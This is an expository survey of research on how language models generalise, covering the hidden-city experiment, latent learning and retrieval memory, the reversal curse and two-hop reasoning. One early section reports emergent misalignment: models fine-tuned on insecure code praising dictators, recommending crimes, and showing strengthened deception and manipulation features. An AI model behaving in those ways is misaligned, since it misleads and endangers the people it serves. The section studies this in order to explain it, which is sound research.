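Swapping concepts shows how a trained model uses what it has learned. Training experiments can also test whether a model forms a general conclusion from scattered examples and then applies it to a new case. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of new documents. These gave distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". A document might say that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, but none said that it was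 Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer.

The researchers trained ten versions of the model, each with five hidden cities and 5,045 examples per city. They then asked direct questions without letting the model reason in writing. It named the correct city 56 per cent of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with wrong answers from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent. The new material had never mentioned food, so the model had to combine the hidden location with knowledge from its original training.

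In another task, the model learned 19 simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. It could write definitions of most of the simpler ones, and it could work out an input from an output although it was trained only on the opposite order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this reversal worked where others have failed because the functions were simple rules rather than arbitrary links between names, and because the model could already invert functions. The model did less well at combining functions, beating the baseline by only 6 per cent when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another.

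GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both models. But the researchers called the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would show it in situations that mattered for safety. They had also built each dataset around a pattern for the model to find, whereas ordinary training text is not organized that way.

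### Traits that spread beyond their examples

Narrow training can also give a model an unintended general trait. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took an aligned model, one trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data explained that the same code was for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the original study 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

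There are two main explanations for why learning to write bad code also changes a model's unrelated behaviour. The model may use the bad code as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be, and then produce other things such a character would say. That would involve going from examples to a general concept and then to new instances. Or the changes that make it write bad code may happen to affect unrelated behaviour without any general concept in between.

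Nadaf looked for the character directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The model read the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in its internal activity therefore reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four areas, including code and sports, and found four main directions of difference in each. The sets from different areas had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random sets of four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The model therefore had something like a general representation of recklessness before any harmful training.

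Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the same activity to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. The second result is more convincing, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have left the model with nothing to generalise. Nadaf also did not reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code in the model's answers. The educational code produced slightly more misalignment, at 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, than the insecure code, at 1.8 to 5.2 per cent.

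Research on other models supports the same conclusion. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model restored almost normal behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity. It instead compares the model's representations of the training data to see whether the spread of bad behaviour should have been surprising. The objection applies more to the label "persona" than to the experimental finding that one internal direction can produce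 many kinds of bad answer.

### From a concept to a particular memory

None of these experiments required a model to retrieve a specific memory. In the Dallas example, the model only had to name a city, Austin, which many texts link with Texas. Getting from the idea of a spider to one particular spider seen years ago is harder, because general knowledge doesn't include the details of that spider.

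The hidden-city experiment shows the gap most clearly, because the researchers knew exactly which documents the model had learned from. They also placed up to 200 of those documents in the context of a model without the extra training. That model essentially failed to identify the city, and did little better with 200 documents than with 10. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably learned the city's identity during training, and was unlikely to be recalling its examples and working out the answer when asked. Such a model can infer that "City 50337" is Paris and go on to French food, but the experiment gives no reason to think it can recover any one of the 5,045 documents behind that conclusion.

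This matters little for writing a sonnet, but a great deal for recalling a fact that appeared only once or twice in training. The work on misalignment has the same limit. A model with a strengthened deception feature produces new deceptive answers, but it doesn't identify the texts from which it learned about deception. Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of the features they studied by searching a million web documents from an open collection of training text, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The researchers linked the concept to particular texts themselves, and they had access to the documents when they did so.

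## The view that the gap lies in memory, not in reasoning

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Stanford University, think this difficulty with particular documents is the main problem. They argued in September 2025 that language models can reverse a fact or combine it with others if it is in their context, but fail if it is only in their weights. On this view, models reason well enough but have no way to bring the relevant experience back into the context to reason about it. The researchers propose episodic memory as part of the solution. They claim that networks generalise badly from their weights in one particular way, not overall.

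### Learning something before it is useful

Their name for the missing ability, latent learning, comes from experiments on rats that the psychologists Blodgett and Tolman described in 1929 and 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored any food or water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place, so they had learned where the food or water was before they needed it. Damage to the hippocampus impaired this kind of learning in some later experiments but not in others.

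Lampinen and colleagues think that artificial networks mostly learn what helps with the task they are training on. They formalize this with a model that reads an input x and a task t and learns to produce the correct output, f(x, t). For example, x might be a document, t a question about it and f(x, t) the answer. The same document could also contain the answer to a different question, t′, that never appears with it in training.

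In the Plato example from the first section, x is the sentence itself, t asks whom Plato taught and t′ asks who taught Aristotle. The researchers predict the following results after training on x and t:

| Question | Sentence in the context | Sentence only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (t) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (t′) | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three correct answers show that the model remembers the fact and can reverse it when given it. The fourth case still fails because training changes the weights only to make the tokens in the training text more probable. That text contains t and its answer, so training on it doesn't push the weights towards "Plato" as the answer to t′. This is true even if the model has learned from other documents how to answer questions like t′, and even if it would have predicted that someone might ask this one.

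Associations can sometimes fill the gap. For instance, if every question about a document had the same answer, the model would get t′ right without having seen it.

### Reversals and codebooks

The researchers tested the prediction on transformers that they trained from scratch, most of them with 12 layers. One dataset had 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, so if dax are fiercer than fep, then fep are meeker than dax. The training documents stated all 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of them in reverse as well. The researchers then tested whether the model could supply the remaining 200 reversals.

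The training data included 99 per cent of the reversals, and one in eight documents contained a fact together with its reverse. The model could recall the 200 test facts in their original direction and could reverse a fact that appeared in its context. Yet it scored close to zero on the reversals missing from the training data.

Another dataset used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's translations, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some symbols out of every message but kept them in the list. The trained model could recite the list, and it could encode the missing symbols when the list was in its context. Without the list in context, it again scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols.

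They then gave the same kind of model a simulated episodic memory, which they call oracle retrieval. Before the model worked on an example, a program placed several earlier training documents in its context. At least one contained the information the model needed, and in these two tests the others were random distractors. The relevant document was identified in advance, so the model did no searching. The model did very well on the missing reversals and the missing code symbols. On the other tests it did about as well as the ordinary model.

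The extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. A model without retrieval still failed when given much larger batches of training text, and so did a model that always received irrelevant documents.

### Practice at using a document

Receiving the right document was not enough either. When the researchers removed the training documents that stated a fact together with its reverse, the model with retrieval got only about 12 per cent of the missing reversals right. In a similar test with the codebooks, it scored about 6 per cent.

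Those documents mattered because they gave the model practice at in-context learning, which means using one part of a text to work out another. After reading "dax are fiercer than fep", a model can predict the rest of "fep are meeker than dax" by looking back and reversing the comparison. Retrieved documents offered similar practice, but the model learned much less from them, possibly because it could memorise the answers to most training examples and so had little need to use them.

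A retrieved fact helps only a model that has learned to reason with facts in its context, so the problem is not entirely one of memory. Large language models probably get much of their practice at this from ordinary text, which often restates the same information in different ways, but the researchers had to provide it for these small models.

### Categories and mazes

The other two tests produced smaller gains. In one, the model read 11,000 short articles about 1,100 entities arranged in a hierarchy, much as eagles are birds and birds are animals. It then chose among 64 possible answers to questions about reversed facts and two-step inferences. The ordinary model did fairly well when associations could help. For example, it might infer that eagles have wings because it associates eagles with other birds. Both models did worse when all the options came from the same branch of the hierarchy.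 Retrieval then had a clearer advantage, but it was still modest, which the researchers attribute to the lack of documents that offered clean practice at in-context learning.

The last test was a computer version of the rat experiments. An agent moved through mazes and could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Each maze contained 20 objects, 15 of which served as destinations during training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. The test was whether it could go to them when asked.

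One version trained the agent to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. The other used reinforcement learning on images from 3,072 mazes and gave the agent five destinations in a row in the same maze, so that it had a reason to remember what it passed. In both versions, retrieval made the agent significantly better at reaching the five untrained objects, but the agent still did much worse on these than on the trained destinations. When trained on only 100 mazes, the reinforcement-learning agent did not generalise well even with retrieval.

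Lampinen and colleagues suggest that turning a memory into a long series of moves is harder than recalling a single fact. Part of the shortfall may be technical, because the reinforcement-learning agents received their memories as internal states that an earlier version of the network had saved, and later training may have made those states harder to use. But the agents had the right memory and still often failed, so a better memory would not solve the whole problem.

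### The same facts in the context and in the weights

These experiments used small models and artificial data. An earlier study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), made a similar comparison with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model received the same documents either as fine-tuning data or in its context. The first set of documents consisted of 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities, from the study that named the reversal curse. Given a description, the model had to pick the right name from four.

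With the documents in its context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model consistently chose names that had come at the end of a training example, whatever the description. So it had learned a misleading pattern about which names can be answers, as well as failing to retrieve the fact.

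The advantage of context was smaller for invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The nonsense words may be part of the reason, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model much worse at using the documents in its context. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning. Both methods worked poorly when the documents revealed only which larger category something belonged to and the model had to infer the rest. Models therefore vary in how well they reason in context, and episodic memory can help only as much as that ability allows.

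The hidden-city experiment in the previous section had the opposite result. Fine-tuning worked there and documents in the context did not, probably because the task was different. Reversing a fact requires one specific document, while locating a city requires combining many weak clues, which gradual changes to the weights do well.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no episodic memory. They put the training documents in the model's context, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of them, and added these to the training data. After fine-tuning on the larger set, the model did about as well on the celebrity questions as it did with the documents in its context, and it did better on many of the category questions. The weights can therefore store a reversed fact if training includes it.

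The drawback is that somebody has to predict which consequences will matter. The method is a form of amortised inference, discussed earlier under search, in which the model does the work before the question arrives. A retrieval system doesn't need that prediction because it searches after the question arrives, but it then has to find the right document. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to complement each other.

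### A fast store beside a slow learner

James McClelland, a co-author of both studies, helped develop a theory of the brain in which two systems divide the work in a similar way. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, began with amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampal system, a patient known as HM had great difficulty forming new memories. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intellect seemed intact. In two studies, rats showed no sign of remembering an experience if their hippocampal system was damaged within a day of it, while later damage did much less harm. These findings suggested that new memories depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become established in the neocortex.

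McClelland and colleagues explained this with the behaviour of artificial networks. A network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so a large change to store one new experience can damage what it already knows. It can learn the general structure of its experiences only slowly, from many different examples mixed together. But an animal can't always learn slowly. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of someone who narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole and needs to avoid the place from then on, without waiting for further encounters.

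According to the theory, the hippocampus stores such an episode immediately. It gives even similar experiences distinct patterns of activity, so that they don't interfere with each other, and it strengthens the connections among the neurons in each pattern. Seeing the watering hole again activates part of the pattern, and the strengthened connections activate the rest, including the lion, in a process called pattern completion. Replay during rest, described earlier, runs about 20 times faster than the original events, and the neocortex learns from it gradually.

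Pattern completion is the kind of downward path in dispute, because it recovers a whole episode from a partial cue. It can also run in either direction. The stored pattern doesn't mark the place as the cue and the lion as the answer, so seeing a lion could bring back the watering hole. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, which presents a mathematical version of the theory, treats each replay as a chance for the neocortex to learn to produce one neuron's activity from that of others. Replays that used different neurons as the target could in principle teach the neocortex several directions from the same episode, much as the extra training data did for Gemini.

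The 1995 paper also described memories that form without the hippocampus as inflexible. They seem to have the most influence when a later situation closely matches the one in which they formed. That description also fits a model that can say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. Earlier work on the theory mostly presented the hippocampus as protection against forgetting. In the latent-learning study, Lampinen and colleagues instead stress that it may let people use old experiences in new ways.

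Episodic memory may itself support some reasoning. People who learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C can often infer that A goes with C, and the hippocampus seems to be involved. Kumaran and colleagues describe a model in which A retrieves the A–B memory, which then re-enters the system as a cue for retrieving B–C. In this case, retrieval and inference are hard to separate.

In *The Schema Spectrum*, Samiei, Precup and Richards question the sharp division between specific and general memories, and place memories along a spectrum of abstraction. In a classic experiment by Frederic Bartlett, readers of European background recalled that characters in an indigenous North American story had gone fishing or sailing, when the text said they had gone seal hunting. Their general knowledge had altered the details. Unlike the oracle, people don't retrieve an exact record, so a brain-like memory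 might bring back the right episode with some facts wrong.

Shea (2023) explains in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* that an ordinary deep network combines memory and computation in its weights. Engineers can add a separate store of exact records, which lets a system learn from a single experience without disturbing anything else. For example, a game-playing program can record every position it meets and the reward that followed, then judge a new position by averaging the rewards of the most similar ones. But the longer the program plays, the more records it has to search, and it needs a measure of similarity that picks out the right ones.

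### Finding a memory from an abstract cue

The oracle removes this difficulty. In the imitation-based maze version, the researchers' program selected memories that came from the same maze and included the target object, and they found that the memories also had to start at or near the agent's current position. They acknowledge that they deliberately avoided the question of how to retrieve memories well, and that people can't always recall what they need either.

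"Who taught Aristotle?" is an easy case for search, because the question shares two words with the sentence that answers it. The artificial reversals would be harder. Each invented entity appears in about 40 of the 20,000 original facts, so a search for "fep" would return dozens of them. A search for "meeker" would miss the relevant fact, which contains "fiercer". To find it, the search program would need data showing that the two words are opposites, which is some of the knowledge that the model is supposed to apply afterwards.

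An abstract cue may share no words with the right memory. For example, a puzzle about socks in a drawer and one about birthdays in a crowd can both depend on the principle that if there are more items than containers, some container must hold at least two. Someone who recognises the principle in the first puzzle and then remembers the second has gone from a general rule to a specific case. A retrieval system that could do this would provide the step from abstract to concrete that critics say is missing. The memory view therefore moves the difficult step from the language model to the retrieval system.

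Sometimes a system can reach such a memory in stages. Kumaran and colleagues describe a network that answers "Where is the milk?" from a story. It first retrieves "Joe left the milk", then combines that sentence with the question to retrieve "Joe travelled to the office". The second sentence doesn't mention milk, but the first links it to the question. This works only when the store contains a suitable link.

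BRIGHT, a set of 1,384 real queries, tests the harder kind of search. According to *QReason* (2026), the queries require connections that go beyond shared words or superficial similarity of meaning. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), in some parts of the test a system must find solved problems that use the same theorem as a new one or are otherwise analogous to it. The usual score runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when the relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results.

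*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) brings together published results for the original queries. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, averages 14.5. Two systems designed for this kind of search, ReasonIR-8B and RaDeR, average 24.4 and 25.5, and a newer model with four billion weights reaches 28.9. Its scores on the 12 parts of the test range from 10.7 to 43.7. The systems had different training and evaluation procedures, so small differences between them mean little. Training roughly doubles the score of word matching, but even the best of these systems usually falls far short of placing the right documents at the top. (These results are for a single search. Agents that search repeatedly are a separate matter.)

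Other abstract cues are even harder to capture by similarity. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) uses a newer test, OBLIQ-Bench, whose queries concern a text's stance, intent or irony, and notes that similarity-based systems are known to fail on them. For instance, a query may ask for ironic praise, but a passage that fits may never mention irony.

Many systems that give language models a memory of their own past work still use similarity to choose what to retrieve. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) stores records of successful attempts at tasks. It represents each task as a vector and retrieves the records of old tasks whose vectors point in directions most similar to the new task's vector, a method the paper calls "intentionally simple". A small network then compresses the retrieved records into a fixed number of vectors, which a teacher model reads as part of its context.

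According to *ExpWeaver* (2026), most such systems store experiences as written summaries and retrieve them by text similarity. ExpWeaver instead stores experiences as vectors and feeds them directly into the model's internal activity, without a separate retrieval model. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) also avoids written summaries. It trains a small separate module on each experience, so that learning from one doesn't overwrite another, and retrieves modules when a new problem arrives.

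A retrieval system could also learn from whether its choices were useful. *ExpHarness* (2026) has a language model attempt each task once with the retrieved experiences and once without them. The retrieval system receives the reward

r = score with − score without + η × score with,

where η is zero or a small positive number chosen by the developers. If the model scores 0.7 with the experiences and 0.5 without them, and η is 0.1, the reward is 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.27. An experience can earn a high reward without resembling the new task at all, so this method could in principle learn to follow abstract connections. But the reward measures only whether the retrieved material helped. A general hint that suits many problems could earn as much as the one episode that matches the cue, and the evaluation, on standard questions in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, doesn't separate the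 two.

Poorly chosen memories can also do harm. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to use retrieved records of earlier tasks, mostly completed by a scripted expert. They report that agents can generalise worse when the relevant records are missing or poorly matched to the task, and that learning from their own failed attempts helped in some environments but not others. The memory was fixed, so the agents never had to decide which experiences to keep or how to combine old ones into something more general.

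## Whether a fact learned in one direction can be recalled in the other

A model would have less need of a retrieval system if it could recall a fact from its weights in either direction. Research on concepts inside transformers gives some reason to expect this, since a single representation of France helped a model answer questions about the country's capital, language and currency. But if Marblestone's argument is right, a network trained on only one question should fail at its reverse. Lampinen and colleagues also expect failure, but only when the fact is missing from the context.

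### Invented composers and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the problem its name. They used GPT-4 to invent facts about celebrities who don't exist, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". For 30 of the celebrities, every training document put the name before the description. For another 30, every document put the description first. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be turned round. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases for each order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this and then asked about the first two sets in both orders. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these percentages of correct answers:

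| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50.0 is lower than the 96.7 partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

A model that answers wrongly may still have partly learned the fact, so the researchers also checked whether it gave the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training data. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. Changing the training settings, using a different family of models and training on a dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help either. But when the statement was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed it at least 96 per cent of the time.

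The best-known example involves a real person. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 79 per cent of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parents from these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, although one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. (A note under one of the paper's charts gives 28 per cent.)

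Berglund and colleagues treat this second result as tentative. The test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, which favoured that direction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, though Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they could only suppose that Cruise's name appears before his mother's more often than after it.

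### Finding one person among 100,000

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, independently found the same failure in networks they trained from scratch on data they fully controlled. The data consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. Every biography began with the person's name. In their inverse search test, the model received some or all of these details and had to name the person.

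This is the closest controlled test of recalling one particular memory from a description. The model had been trained on the task with half of the people, so it had learned what kind of answer was required. It had also been trained on the biographies of the other half, and with suitable training data it could give their details from their names. Yet it scored close to zero at naming them from their details, even when it was given all six and needed to produce only a first name. Writing five versions of each biography, shuffling the sentences, repeating the full name in every sentence, using larger networks and training on 50 times as much data made no difference. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some details before the name, so that the question no longer reversed the order of the training text.

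GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. It did better with the Bible when it wrote out its steps, giving the verse's number, such as 9:5, then subtracting one and recalling verse 9:4. Allen-Zhu and Li think this works because many online copies of the Bible put numbers both before and after the verses, so the model can recall a number from its verse and a verse from its number.

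Allen-Zhu and Li last checked GPT-4 and Llama-3 in May 2024, when both still failed at inverse search. Those are old models now, and these results can't say how often a current one would fail. A model trained on more text is likelier to have seen a given fact in both orders, so a better score on famous people wouldn't show that it had learned to reverse facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. A fact that appears only once or twice may never appear in the other order. (Their remedy is to train on text in both directions, which the next section takes up.)

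### What the training signal changes

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, shows why this happens. For a document in which a name A comes before a description B, it is

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B given A).

Reducing the first term makes the name (A) more likely at the start of a document, and reducing the second makes the description (B) more likely after the name. Recalling the name from the description depends on p(A given B), which appears in neither term.

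Suppose a model is just a table of scores, with a row for each current word and a column for each possible next word. Softmax turns each row into probabilities. If there are four words and every score is zero, every probability is 0.25. Training on the text "A B" changes the scores in row A. With a learning rate of 1, the score for B rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other three scores each fall by 0.25. This raises p(B given A) from 0.25 to 0.48. Row B has not changed, so p(A given B) is still 0.25.

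A transformer uses the same weights for many words, so training on "A is B" could have some effect on recalling A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training update alters the network's representation of A so that it contains information about B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would help with later recall in the other direction, but the update only reflects how well the network predicted B from A. Linking B back to A in the weights would also do little to improve predictions during training, because A is already in the context when the network reads B.

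Berglund and colleagues discuss a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that supports this account in models with up to 52 billion weights. Grosse's team estimated how much each training example influenced a given output. Examples in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than reversed ones, which seemed only to make the output more likely regardless of what came before it.

If models fail to recall facts in reverse because their training loss is one-way, a model with a different objective should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different objective, scored about 80 per cent on a task where Llama scored zero.

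The model still has the fact, however. A program could probably find the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* using the kind of search Byrnes described, which would check how well the description fits after each celebrity's name. For the invented biographies, that search would take about 100,000 runs of the model, and a single forward pass from the description doesn't do it.

### Word order and the meaning of "son"

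A model might also fail because it doesn't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues tested changed the relation and the order of the names together, so they couldn't tell the two causes apart. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated them by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on paragraphs about invented families. For most families, the text said both that A is the father of B and that B is the son of A. For the test families, it said only that A is the father of B. The researchers could then ask three kinds of question:

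| Question | Answer | Order of names | Uses the inverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | B | As in training | No |
| Who is the son of A? | B | As in training | Yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | No |

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95 per cent of questions like the second, so they had learned how "father" and "son" are related. They did far worse on questions like the third, which uses the same relation as the training text but reverses the order of the names. Symmetric relations such as friendship showed the same gap. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

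The reversed scores weren't always near zero, and on facts stated in the text they reached about 50 per cent in the best case, possibly because each paragraph contained several shuffled sentences and B's name sometimes came before A's. The study used only a few relations and template sentences, and most of its results come from single training runs. But it shows that a model can apply an inverse relation and still be unable to recall a fact in the opposite order from its training.

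*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the next-token loss does not depend on direction, because a body of text and its exact reversal have the same loss once the words and positions are relabelled. This seems at first to contradict the strong effect of training order.

Sahasrabudhe compares two training runs, one on ordinary text and one on the same text backwards, while Zhu and colleagues compare two questions put to one trained model. A model trained on backwards text would presumably have the reverse difficulty: it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son but not Tom Cruise's mother. The loss is not biased toward either direction, but each training text comes in one order, and predicting the next token trains the model only in that order.

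Sahasrabudhe's position paper, which reports no experiments, also traces part of the reversal curse to this symmetry and suggests that future training objectives should build in a direction. The argument doesn't support that step. Its proof reverses the causal mask together with the text, so the network predicts the same words from the same evidence as before. This doesn't show that an ordinary left-to-right network would learn backwards text equally well. The network that had to factorise products of primes did much worse than the one that multiplied them. In any case, a stronger directional bias wouldn't help a network answer a question that runs the other way.

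### Whether people have the same difficulty

Most people can recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall material in reverse. In one, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which led some researchers to think the two depend on different mechanisms. Other primates that learn something in one temporal order often fail to transfer it to the opposite order. Brains are sensitive to direction too, so the reversal curse alone doesn't prove that networks lack something brains have.

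The effect seems much weaker in people, though. People are slower or less accurate when recalling facts in reverse, while the fine-tuned GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect this stark in people. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also name the first woman in space when asked.

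Reciting a list backwards is also a different task from recalling one half of a pair when given the other. It is more like being given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and recalling the one before it, which few readers could do. Allen-Zhu and Li accept that inverse search can be hard for people, so they added tasks with Chinese idioms and poems that they believe many high-school graduates in China would find simple. GPT-4 had great difficulty with these tasks.

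Timing also complicates the comparison. Memory experiments often test people on short lists soon after they have studied them, which resembles giving a model a fact in its context. GPT-3 could reverse facts almost perfectly when they were in its context. Testing people on facts they learned long ago and only ever met in one order would match the celebrity experiment more closely.

People can also use forward recall to answer a backward question, much as GPT-4 did with the verse numbers. To find the letter before Q, for example, a person can start at M and recite until she reaches Q.

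### Combining facts learned in separate documents

Models sometimes fail even when every step runs in the learned direction. Suppose a model learns that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question because the model has to go from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-hop question by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

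In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, 693 pairs of invented facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included, as practice, a two-hop question that required combining both facts, along with its answer. On the other 243, the models could recall each fact separately, and they usually answered the two-hop question correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer without writing out that step, they did no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the two-hop curse.

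A network that can recall a fact may still struggle with a simple step that depends on it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks that could give almost anyone's birth date. One of them then practised classifying birth months as odd or even, using 10,000 people as examples. On new people it was right only 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it wrote the month down first, it was right 94 per cent of the time.

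One explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong layers. A forward pass runs only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model has to find Hay in a lower layer than the one where it looks up Hay's birthplace. But if training spread facts evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed.

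They suspect that the model represents Hay in two different ways. From "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce Hay's name as output, but to look up Hay's birthplace, it needs the representation it forms when it reads the name. Writing the name out solves the problem because the model can then read it as input. The failure resembles the reversal curse, where the model can also produce an item but can't use it as a starting point.

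*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) gives some support to this idea. Adding training examples that map each linking item to itself was enough to produce two-hop answers in artificial tests. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that a simplified model trained separately on A to B and B to C can't go directly from A to C, because training on "A B" lowers the score for C in row A of the model's table of scores. A deep network can do better in principle, because one layer can use what an earlier layer has computed.

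*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the idea in models with seven or eight billion weights. After fine-tuning, a model might correctly say that a woman is now a citizen of Japan but, when asked for her country's head of state, name the head of state of her old country. Fine-tuned models got about 30 per cent of such questions right. Shi then looked at the model's internal activity at the phrase for "her country", late in the network, where the second step, from country to head of state, finishes using it. In one model, this activity was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 per cent afterwards.

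The second step starts using the phrase in earlier layers. When Shi replaced the activity at the phrase in one of those layers with what the original model produces there on reading "This is about Japan", accuracy in the same model rose to about 54 per cent. The second step therefore worked when it received Japan in the right form. Shi went on to add a term to the training loss, calculated at the later layer:

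extra loss = |activity at "her country" − activity on reading "Japan"|² / |activity on reading "Japan"|².

With this term, and another that kept facts about other people unchanged, the models answered 62 to 71 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent on the same chains with their original facts. The result comes from a single-author preprint and needs replication. If it holds up, it weakens the case for episodic memory as the only remedy, because the improvement came from changing how training stored a fact in the weights.

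Japan is an easy linking item, however, because the model has already learned a great deal about it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used only invented people. Its GPT-2 models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding two-hop material about some of the people to the original training raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76 per cent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine versions of the experiment. The models had apparently learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method.

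*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also finds that two-hop answers fail when the second step differs from those the model was trained on. The lower layers then still represent the linking item correctly, but the upper layers have mostly learned to turn it into an output.

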